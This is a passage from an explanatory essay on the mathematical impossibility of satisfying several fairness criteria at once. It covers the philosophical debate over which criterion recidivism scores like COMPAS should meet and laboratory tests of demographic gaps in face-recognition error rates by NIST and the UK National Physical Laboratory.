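When base rates differ, equal selection rates also conflict with calibration and with equal error rates. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. If a score has equal error rates and flags 70% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it in both groups, it will flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, a score can have both equal selection rates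 and equal error rates only if it carries no information about the outcome.

### What the theorems assume

Both proofs require unequal base rates and imperfect prediction. With equal base rates, an agency could meet all three Kleinberg conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though a judge couldn't use those scores to tell who is riskier.

The proofs also take the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who change their behaviour in response to how an agency will classify them. The agency first randomises some decisions to make the error rates equal. It then changes the rewards or penalties that follow from each decision until both groups behave alike, which equalises the base rates and removes the conflict. However, two people with the same classification may then face different penalties because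 they belong to different groups. The model seems to suit fines or audits, where people can anticipate the rules, better than a secret score that few defendants understand.

Another assumption is that the outcome is yes or no. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score predicts 0.25 for everyone in the lower half of the range and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and group membership has no other link to the outcome. This score satisfies both calibration and balance, even though it is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ. The conflict returns if one group's share rises steadily with the outcome and the predictions never exaggerate differences between people. The counterexample fails the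 second condition because people just below and just above the midpoint have nearly the same outcome but get predictions 0.5 apart.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) distinguishes the score from the decision based on it. A calibrated score can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates, provided the data are informative enough about both groups. This is consistent with the Kleinberg theorem, which concerns average scores. Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decisions, so even with equal error rates, flags will be right more often in the group with the higher base rate.

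### How much slack near-equality needs

Few agencies would insist on exactly equal rates. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if their three conditions nearly hold, then the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect, but they do not put this in a form that an agency could easily use. Smola and Smola derive an exact relation. For a calibrated score, with x and y taken from one group,

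base rate gap × (x + 1 − y) = weighted average of the two gaps in average score

The two gaps are the differences between the groups' average scores, one among people with the outcome and one among people without it. Each gap is weighted by the share of such people in the other group. In the example above, the left side is 0.1 × (0.40 + 0.40) = 0.08, so the weighted average of the two gaps must be 8 points. The only gap in that example was 13 points, among people with no new arrest, who make up 60% of the second group. Halving either the base rate gap or the errors would halve the required weighted average.

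Elzayn and Goldin find a similar relation that also covers scores that are not calibrated in each group, as long as they are calibrated for the population as a whole. Again with suitable weights,

error gaps + calibration gaps = mean squared error × [P(group | event) − P(group | no event)]

They call the right side the "total unfairness budget". For ProPublica's counts with the threshold at 4, it is about 0.226 × (0.663 − 0.547) = 0.026. Unequal error rates make up about 56% of it, and differences in re-arrest rates among people with the same classification make up the other 44%. The first part reflects harsher treatment of Black defendants with a given outcome, and the second reflects grades that understate their chance of re-arrest. At a given level of accuracy, shrinking one part enlarges the other. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the total can be small even when some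 gaps are not.

When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data from Broward County, the total fell as the models became more accurate. Methods meant to improve fairness mostly reduced one kind of gap while increasing another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. The flaws in the data matter little here, because Elzayn and Goldin were checking arithmetic that holds for any data.

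Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*, arguing that false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV can often all be made nearly equal across groups at the same time. In their analysis, a tolerance of 5 percentage points on each measure was enough when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

For example, suppose that in the two invented groups of 300, flags are right 62.5% of the time in group A and 57.5% in group B, and the score fails to flag 32.5% of the people with new arrests in A and 27.5% in B. The identity then gives false positive rates of 40.5% and 35.7%, so three gaps of about 5 points replace the single gap of 16. A 5-point tolerance is harder to meet in Broward, because its base rates are further apart. With about 61% of flags right, that tolerance would be enough only if the score flagged no more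 than about half of the people with new arrests. Among defendants with new arrests, COMPAS flagged 72% of those who were Black and 52% of those who were white.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets on exams, loans, diabetes and social conditions. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, they looked for a list of people to flag that met all three tolerances, with at least 30% of the flags wrong. They found one in all but three cases. One of the three was a Ukrainian-language exam with an overall base rate of 7% and a gap of just 6.4 points between girls' and boys' results. Low base rates make the problem harder because the same gap in percentage points means a larger ratio between the odds. Dividing people by both race and sex generally makes it harder too, because the gaps between the smaller groups are at least as wide.

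This success rate calls for caution for two reasons. First, the search used the actual outcomes to choose whom to flag, which no forecaster can do. It proves that suitable lists exist, but the researchers acknowledge that finding a model to produce them is an open problem. Second, the tolerance is generous for short lists. If an agency flags only 5% of people, false positive rates are usually very low, so one group's rate can be several times another's even when the difference between them is small, as with false match rates. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which derives further limits from the data, the learning algorithm and the family of models, measures disparities by ratios instead.

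Relaxing the criteria in other ways also has drawbacks. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) keeps calibration exact and requires only one error rate, or one weighted sum of the two, to match across groups. Both conditions can be met, but only by withholding information about some randomly chosen people. *Beyond Incompatibility* offers a way to adjust scores to any chosen mixture of the competing criteria. A method in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) checks whether a given model can meet several tolerances at once and, if not, calculates how far they must all be loosened. The user decides which tolerance to loosen more than the others.

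### What people infer from the theorems

The proofs establish only that some gap must exist. The gap in a particular system can be larger than necessary, for example because the developer used poor data on one group or overlooked a better model.

Many equally accurate models can differ in how they treat groups. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) retrained models on different small samples of the same data. On many datasets, the gap in selection rates between groups varied far more than accuracy did, so retraining alone could produce a less discriminatory model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains why this matters in US law. A lender whose model approves fewer women can defend it by showing that it predicts default. A plaintiff can then point to an alternative that serves the lender equally well with less disparity,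 and the lender can't rebut that evidence by citing the impossibility theorems.

Adding more criteria does not guarantee fairness, either. Smola and Smola prove that whenever the data of two groups differ at all, even if the base rates are equal, a system can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate one that is not on it. The extra criterion may concern a difference that nobody minds, so the result is better evidence against treating a completed checklist as proof of fairness than against any particular system.

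*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) describes a broader worry that any attempt to improve public decisions with algorithms will violate at least one desirable principle. It argues for changing the methods of algorithmic fairness, which rely heavily on formal mathematics and often miss a system's effects in the world. This argument draws on more than the theorems, which also apply to decisions made without algorithms.

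The theorems also do not establish which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Patty and Penn (2023) add in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* that statistics alone do not reveal who benefits from a criterion, because that depends on what people want. For example, a defendant who is likely to reoffend would prefer a mistaken low score to an accurate high one.

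Choosing between fairness criteria requires a judgment about how much harm each kind of error does. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) assume that detaining someone does a fixed fraction c of the harm of a violent crime. If c is 0.2, detention is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is at least 20%, whatever their race, so the best rule has a single threshold. If policymakers also require equal false positive rates, the best rule generally has a different threshold for each race. For example, it might detain white defendants with grades above 4 but Black defendants only with grades above 6. The researchers found that the resulting loss of public safety in Broward could be large. Their calculation counts only the immediate effects of each decision and treats a week in jail as equally harmful for everyone.

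## Arguments over which criterion should apply

The theorems mean that most agencies have to give up at least one criterion, and lawyers, philosophers and economists disagree about which one. Some defend equal error rates, others defend calibration with a single threshold for everyone, and still others think both camps are examining the wrong thing.

### The cost of a wrong flag

A defendant who would not have reoffended may spend weeks in jail and lose a job because a score was too high. The basic case for equal error rates is that, even if such mistakes are unavoidable, it seems unfair for harmless Black defendants to suffer them twice as often as harmless white ones. It doesn't help those wrongly flagged that flags were right about equally often in both groups.

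In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman (2020) adds that predictive parity mainly concerns what to believe, while fairness mainly concerns what to do. Evidence determines what to believe, but the right action also depends on how bad each mistake would be. She describes a doctor who hears that a bat got into a house with a baby. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but still recommends the injections, because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one.

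On this view, predictive parity lets a judge know how much confidence to place in a flag without knowing the defendant's race, but it does not show that the tool treats both groups fairly. Hellman imagines an exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's. Whether it is unfair to men depends mostly on whether the errors raise or lower their grades.

A judge's belief about risk is harder to separate from the decision to detain when the judge uses a threshold. If the same score means a 20% risk in one group and a 30% risk in another, a judge who applies one cut-off to both will start detaining people at a different level of risk in each group. Elzayn and Goldin point out that such a score also gives the judge a reason to consider race when interpreting it.

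Hellman compares groups by the ratio of their false positive rate to their false negative rate, rather than requiring each rate to be equal, because the ratio seems to reflect how seriously a decision-maker takes each mistake. Airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. In ProPublica's counts, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as though Broward County was more concerned about missing reoffenders when it assessed Black defendants, as airport security is about missing terrorists, and more concerned about wrongly flagging people when it assessed white defendants, as courts are about convicting the innocent.

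Hellman accepts the main objection, that these ratios can differ even when everyone faces the same rule. If police arrested 100 random passers-by, a court applying the usual standard of proof would free nearly all of them. Its ratio of mistakes would differ greatly from that of a court applying the same standard to 100 people arrested on strong evidence. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a warning sign, not as proof of unfairness.

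The warning gives officials a reason to spend money checking whether the data exaggerate one group's risk, and to ask whether an accurate score compounds an earlier injustice. If Black children left school early because their schools were worse, officials who rely on a score that counts education are using that injustice to justify treating them worse as adults.

Hellman points out in a footnote that a single outcome can't prove a forecast probability wrong. Suppose a score gives each of ten people a 30% risk of rearrest, and police rearrest three of them. The score was accurate, but if the threshold for high risk is 20%, the other seven count as false positives. Some of what ProPublica counted as error is therefore uncertainty about the future, although it still matters who bears the consequences.

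Hellman proposes making scores more accurate by letting the formula use race to decide which other facts to count. Unstable housing, for example, might predict re-arrest for white defendants but not for Black ones. She argues that US law sometimes allows this, though many designers assume it does not. Elzayn and Goldin's identity supports the general aim, since greater accuracy leaves less unfairness to divide between the criteria. But when Corbett-Davies and colleagues added race to a formula for Broward, it ranked defendants no better. In Broward, at least, a substantial improvement would probably require new information about defendants.

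### Coins in two rooms

The best-known philosophical argument against requiring equal error rates uses coins. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) imagines people who each receive a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. For simplicity, Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as the labelled chances would lead one to expect.

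| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with 60%, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Coins predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predictions of heads that prove right | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

No method could predict better, and the room does not affect any prediction. Yet of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collected, the predictor satisfies only calibration. It violates the other ten, including equal error rates, predictive parity and equal selection rates. Hedden concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

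The gap arises because error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group. The theorems do not explain it, because the rooms have the same base rate. Most coins in room A are far from the 50% threshold and easy to call, while all those in room B are close to it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so it can differ between groups even when the threshold treats people at the margin alike.

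Making the rates equal would require treating identical coins differently. For example, to lower room B's false positive rate to 30%, the predictor could call tails for a randomly chosen quarter of the people with 60% coins. Its predictions would get worse, and those people could reasonably ask why others with the same coin received a different prediction.

Critics object to comparing defendants to coins. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one critic argues that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. The critic accepts that not every system needs to meet the other criteria but suggests that some of the most widely used ones may.

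Hedden acknowledges several differences between his rooms and real groups. Race, unlike a room, affects how people behave and the facts a score uses. Real groups with equal base rates also probably have more similar spreads of risk than his two rooms. He answers that one fair predictor violating a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not always require that criterion.

That is correct, but it settles little about COMPAS, because no label gives a defendant's true risk. Hedden also allows that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, which is close to Hellman's claim. They differ mainly over how strongly a gap in error rates should raise suspicion of unfairness in a real court.

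### What equal rates would cost in Broward

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much public safety Broward County would lose by imposing equal rates. They used 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files and counted only re-arrests for violent crime. Their own risk formula, which did not use race, ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share with medium or high COMPAS grades. They fitted the formula and thresholds on 70% of the data, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

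With a single threshold, the county would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for violence, it would detain 32% of those who are Black and 14% of those who are white. The table shows what happens when the rule must remove a disparity.

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Extra violent crime by released defendants |
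|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

Since the total number of detainees stays the same, jailing a lower-risk person means releasing a higher-risk one. Equal false positive rates require a different threshold for each race, so courts would jail some white defendants at a risk level at which they would release Black defendants. Supporters of a single threshold consider this clearly unequal treatment.

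Cofone and Khern-am-nuai replied in 2026 that fairness appears to reduce public safety only if one treats arrests as an accurate measure of crime. They cite figures showing that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. If arrest data exaggerate the risk posed by Black defendants, a rule that detains fewer of them may predict arrests less well without making anyone less safe.

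Their objection weakens the estimate but does not reduce it to zero. Corbett-Davies and colleagues left drug arrests out of their outcome measure. Arrests for violence may be less distorted, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that those are biased too. The true figure could be lower than 7%, and equalising recorded error rates could correct the bias by too much or too little.

The sample also seems to contain the mistake Barenstein later found in ProPublica's two-year file, which probably makes violent re-arrest look more common than it was.

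### Why calibration is not enough

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show how someone could discriminate with a calibrated score and a single threshold. Suppose that 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. An official who wants to release every white defendant uses arrest history to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. He ignores white defendants' arrest histories and gives them all a score of 20%.

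The scores are calibrated, because among people with a score of 20%, 20% of each race reoffend. But the court detains the riskiest Black defendants and no white defendants. An auditor cannot detect the manipulation from scores and outcomes alone. The auditor would have to look at the inputs and check whether the formula ignores useful information about one group, which is difficult when the formula is secret.

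*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) questions the popular claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everybody. Every defendant belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others.

Suppose that 60 Black defendants and 60 white defendants have the same medium grade, and that each group has 40 men and 20 women. Police re-arrest half of the men and a fifth of the women in each group. The re-arrest rate is then 40% for both races, so the grade is calibrated by race. But a judge could estimate the risk of a white woman with this grade as 40%, using the rate for white defendants, or as 20%, using the rate for women, and calibration by race is no basis for choosing between them.

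Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Checking more groups helps only up to a point, because no imperfect predictor can be calibrated for every group. Hu notes that one can always define a group consisting only of the people the predictor got wrong, and the predictor's scores will not be calibrated for that group.

A supporter of calibration could answer that fairness concerns only certain groups, such as those defined by race or sex, because people have long suffered discrimination on those grounds. This seems a reasonable way to choose what to test, but it replaces a claim about what an individual's score means with a claim about which groups deserve protection. Hu argues that other group criteria have the same problem whenever people use them to show that a system treats individuals fairly, so her argument does not favor equal error rates over calibration.

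In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we do not assume a lack of calibration makes an employer's hiring process unfairly biased, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. One possible answer is that a risk score is presented as a probability, whereas an employer's impression of a candidate usually is not. That would make a miscalibrated score a faulty forecast, but not necessarily an unjust one.

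### When people respond to the score

The coin example assumes that predictions don't affect what they predict. When people know how an agency will judge them, its error rates affect their incentives.

Suppose a tax office fines 70% of the people who cheat in one group and 20% of those who do not. Cheating raises a person's chance of a fine by 50 percentage points. In a second group, the office also fines 70% of cheats but mistakenly fines 40% of honest people. Cheating adds only 30 points there, so people in that group gain less by being honest. Equal error rates would give both groups the same incentive to be honest, regardless of how common cheating is in each.

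Patty and Penn describe a model of crime by Jung and colleagues (2020) that supports this reasoning. In the model, a designer who cares only about discouraging crime will typically choose a rule with equal error rates, so the criterion helps reduce crime instead of making the public less safe.

Patty and Penn also connect the criteria to what individuals want. They assume that people's preferences do not depend on their group and that the behaviour and the decision are each either yes or no. Under these assumptions, if nobody awaiting a decision would rather belong to the other group, the error rates must be equal. Predictive parity corresponds to a similar condition for people who already know their result. Choosing between the criteria therefore depends partly on whether fairness should be judged before or after the agency decides.

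This argument applies less well to bail than to taxes. A pretrial score comes before the conduct it predicts, so a defendant cannot lower it by behaving well afterwards. Some of its inputs, such as age at first arrest, cannot change.

Feedback can also make the effects of a reform hard to predict. In a model of hiring that Patty and Penn developed in other work, concealing applicants' group from an employer can help both sides, harm both, or help one and harm the other. The same policy can have several stable outcomes, because applicants' choices depend on what they expect the employer to do, and the employer's choices depend on what applicants do.

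### Changing the decision

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson argues that choosing a different criterion would not solve the underlying problem. All prediction projects the past into the future, she argues, so in an unequal society any method of predicting crime will produce unequal results. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, arrest records distort the forecast. If poverty and discrimination lead to real differences in offending, even an accurate forecast carries those disadvantages forward. A better measure of offending than arrests could correct the first problem but not the second.

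Courts have to predict even without scores, because a judge who ignores a score must still use much the same history to guess who is dangerous. Mayson accepts this objection and does not recommend simply returning to human judgment. She wants officials to respond to high risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible.

Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* likewise argues for changing the decision itself. Reformers who ask only how to share out errors have accepted that a high score should lead to serious harm. If a court sent reminders and offered transport to people likely to miss a hearing, a false positive would do far less harm than a needless week in jail, and the conflict between the criteria would matter less. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also mention social services and supervision outside jail as alternatives to detention.

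Hedden, on the opposite side of the debate, reaches a similar practical conclusion. He compares a fair score with unfair effects to a charge on driving in a busy city, which reduces traffic but burdens poor commuters most. The city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, officials could keep a score as it is and change the thresholds, the bail system or the social conditions behind the disparity.

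*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains why technical research tends to overlook these options. Much of that research treats a system's purpose, the people subject to it and the available decisions as fixed. This reduces the question of whether a policy is desirable to whether a model has the right properties. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness also reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit. He would instead measure how automated decisions change people's welfare between and within groups.

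However, the office that buys a risk score can rarely rewrite bail law or pay for housing, and it has to use some threshold in the meantime. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) argues that the models themselves must meet requirements of justice, separate from those that apply to decisions, and that engineers are responsible for meeting them. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, proposes treating the fairness of predictions and the fairness of decisions as separate problems because predictions and decisions have different aims. A court could then use a calibrated score and argue separately about whom to detain.

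Mulligan and colleagues blame part of the quarrel on different meanings of "fairness". These meanings come from separate disciplines, and the same score can be fair by one and unfair by another. The criminologists who defended COMPAS took their definition from psychological testing. Some economists look for decision-makers who apply different thresholds to different races. US lawyers distinguish between treating people differently because of race and adopting a rule that harms one race more.

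Mulligan and colleagues offer questions to help people from different fields work out what each means by fairness. Agreeing on terms can show which choices are moral or political, so that engineers do not make those choices without anyone noticing while writing software. It will not end the dispute, since Hellman and Hedden understand each other's definitions and still disagree.

### Where the sides part

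One disagreement is about whose losses count. The law professor Aziz Huq, whose argument Hellman discusses, wants to weigh all of a tool's harms and benefits to a minority group, including those to crime victims. Because much violent crime occurs within racial groups, releasing dangerous Black defendants could harm other Black people. Hellman replies that fairness requires comparing the Black and white people whom the tool scores, because benefits to a defendant's neighbours do not compensate that defendant for being jailed by mistake.

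The choice of criterion also depends on who is harmed by errors. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier mortgage study, co-written by one of them, in which a fairness adjustment raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494. If some of those borrowers defaulted, the lender would lose money, whereas after a mistaken release from jail, a member of the public may get hurt. Someone could reasonably accept the first risk for the sake of equality and reject the second.

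People also disagree about whether arrests, which the tools use as the label, are an accurate measure of crime. Those who trust arrest data think a court reduces public safety when it abandons the single threshold, while those who distrust the data think the change corrects for errors in the label. Mayson has proposed that pretrial tools should predict only arrests for serious violent crime, which probably reflect conduct better than arrests for minor offences. Better evidence could narrow this dispute, but it can't settle whether victims should be included in the comparison.

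The last disagreement concerns what justifies treating people differently. Michele Loi and colleagues (2023) propose that people should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm if they are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes. If only a person's actual future conduct can justify detention, everyone who would not reoffend should have the same chance of going free, which supports equal false positive rates. If risk judged from the available evidence is enough to justify detention, people with the same risk should get the same decision, which supports a single threshold.

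The choice of criterion also depends on whether a flag leads to punishment or help. When a flag leads to jail, a false positive harms the person more than a false negative does. But if it leads to drug treatment or housing, a false negative leaves someone without help, so equal detection rates become more important. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that no metric is perfect and that practitioners must choose between ethical trade-offs according to the setting. A court that uses the same score to detain some people and offer treatment to others may need a different criterion for each use.

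## Laboratory tests of face recognition

People who argue about recidivism scores keep returning to the label, because no record shows who actually committed crimes. Laboratory tests of face recognition mostly avoid this problem because the testers know which photos show the same person and can count mistakes directly.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The most famous test in this field, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined three commercial gender classifiers, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, rather than face recognition. In two photo collections that researchers used to evaluate such software, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could do well on either while failing badly on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled their own collection of photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and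 three European countries, and sorted them by sex and by a skin scale that dermatologists use.

The worst of the three programs got the gender of 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. None of the three got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. The 34.7% figure measures errors in classifying gender, though people often cite it as a rate of misidentification.

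In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, depending on the company. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of these women. Bad publicity seems to have prompted the three companies named in the first test to improve, though nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2018.

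Some people suspected that underexposed photos of dark-skinned people had caused the errors. Grother and colleagues, who ran NIST's own tests, report that IBM released a better classifier and concluded that skin type alone had little effect on its decisions. They still regard the two studies as a warning for face recognition, because face-processing software performed very differently across demographic groups, and some developers' software did much better than others'.

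### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots were labeled by race. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth as a proxy and included only 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration.

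False positives varied between groups far more than false negatives did. One group's false positive rate was often 10 times another's, and sometimes more than 100 times. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

In the immigration portraits, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates. Most algorithms falsely matched women two to five times as often as men. Children and elderly people had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

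False negative rates depended heavily on the algorithm and the photo. Some algorithms failed to match more than 10% of same-person pairs, while others failed on fewer than 0.5%. Black people had the lowest false negative rate of any racial group in the mugshots, but people from Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others in the border photos, which were of poorer quality.

In the mugshots, Black people had more false matches than white people but no more missed matches. An earlier study at the Florida Institute of Technology, using mugshots of about 13,000 people, found more false matches and fewer missed matches among Black people. This suggests that the software gave higher similarity scores to pairs of Black faces, whether or not they showed the same person. It is therefore misleading to describe the software simply as less accurate on Black faces.

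Several algorithms from China were exceptions, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. Some one-to-many algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable gap in false positives. When NIST announced the study, it noted that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, but that one-to-many searches generally produced more false positives for Black women. Grother and colleagues refused to average the results because an agency normally uses one algorithm, and the average describes none of them.

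The study did not include pictures from surveillance cameras or the internet, which police often have to use. It also did not try to explain the gaps.

### What has changed since 2019

Overall accuracy has improved greatly. In the lecture *Face Recognition*, Grother (June 2026) describes adding his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people. Current algorithms could find it even when searching with a full-profile photo taken ten years later.

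The gaps in false positives have not closed as much. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the web page for its continuing tests, the agency now sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 pairs of strangers match overall. It then compares false positive rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and pairs each person only with strangers from the same group.

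Grother's lecture includes results for an algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. The false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times as high. Differences of a hundredfold or more therefore remained in a commercial product years after NIST's warning. These results cover extreme groups and a single algorithm, so they do not show that gaps have grown since 2019.

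The lecture also covers searches of a gallery for people who are not in it. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that about 1 in 500 of these searches for Eastern European women returned a false match. At that threshold, one algorithm returned another East Asian woman in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women, while the equivalent rate for Eastern European men was about 1 in 1,300. The worst algorithm in the charts had a rate of about 40% for East Asian women. Another algorithm had rates between roughly 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 for every group, with the highest rate for Eastern European men.

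In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that NIST's latest results put it in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives, and that its algorithm made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 version in matching border photos to visa photos. Companies advertise only their good results, but the fairness result fits what NIST found about IDEMIA in 2019. Buyers can evidently get an algorithm with small gaps between groups, and Grother advises agencies to avoid algorithms with larger ones.

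Rates of missed matches also still differ widely between age groups. An algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024 failed to find 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who were enrolled in their early teens and searched for ten years later. Searches work best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60, whose faces change more slowly.

### British police algorithms and their thresholds

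The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used the same 401 volunteers and gallery of about 180,000 images as in its Idemia test. The gallery had around 30,000 custody photos for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

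With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the searches for people in the gallery. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The last five columns give the share of searches for people not in the gallery that returned a false match.

| Threshold | Right person found | All | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
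| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Home Office published the test in December 2025, news reports quoted 9.9% for Black women, usually alongside 5.5% for Black people overall, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. These figures apply only at a threshold of 0.8. The test included just 60 Black women, so the 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points, but the difference from Black men is far too large to be due to chance.

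Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the software then found only 83% of the Black men who were in the gallery, compared with 99% of the Asian men. It also found fewer people overall. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects.

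Finding no false matches in a test does not prove that the true rate is zero. A common rule of thumb is that if an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Perhaps 600 of the searches for absent people used photos of Black women, which would put the limit at 0.5%. But photos of the same woman tend to produce similar results, and if each woman counts as one trial, the limit is 5%.

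The laboratory had earlier tested NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police uses for live scanning. ID Tech Wire reported one false positive at a threshold of 0.62 and none at 0.64, and concluded that the higher setting completely eliminates the possibility of demographic bias. Again, the sample is too small to support that conclusion.

A false match can harm the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect. This person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photo, so the choice of search photos also affects which groups are harmed. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match the people police arrest, most of whom are white men, the shares became 9% and 29%. It concluded that the mix of search photos can matter more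 than the algorithm's bias. However, the gallery in this calculation was still evenly balanced, unlike a real custody database.

According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the tested version dates from 2020, and Cognitec has updated it several times since. The Home Office says it has bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The new algorithm could still have a gap between groups, because in the Cognitec test even the difference between 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women at a threshold of 0.85 was too small to be judged significant.

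### How errors grow with the gallery

The earlier figure of 16% for a gallery of 180,000 photos comes from a formula. Suppose the person is not in a gallery of N photos, and let f be the false match rate for each comparison.

1. A single comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f.
2. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them avoid one with probability (1 − f)ᴺ.
3. The search therefore returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

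| Photos in gallery | f = 1 in a million | f = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |

When N × f is small, it is a good approximation to the chance that someone who isn't on the list will be falsely matched. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks each visitor against 500 known cheats (N), with a false match rate of one in a million (f). A visitor who isn't on the list has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino will get about five false matches.

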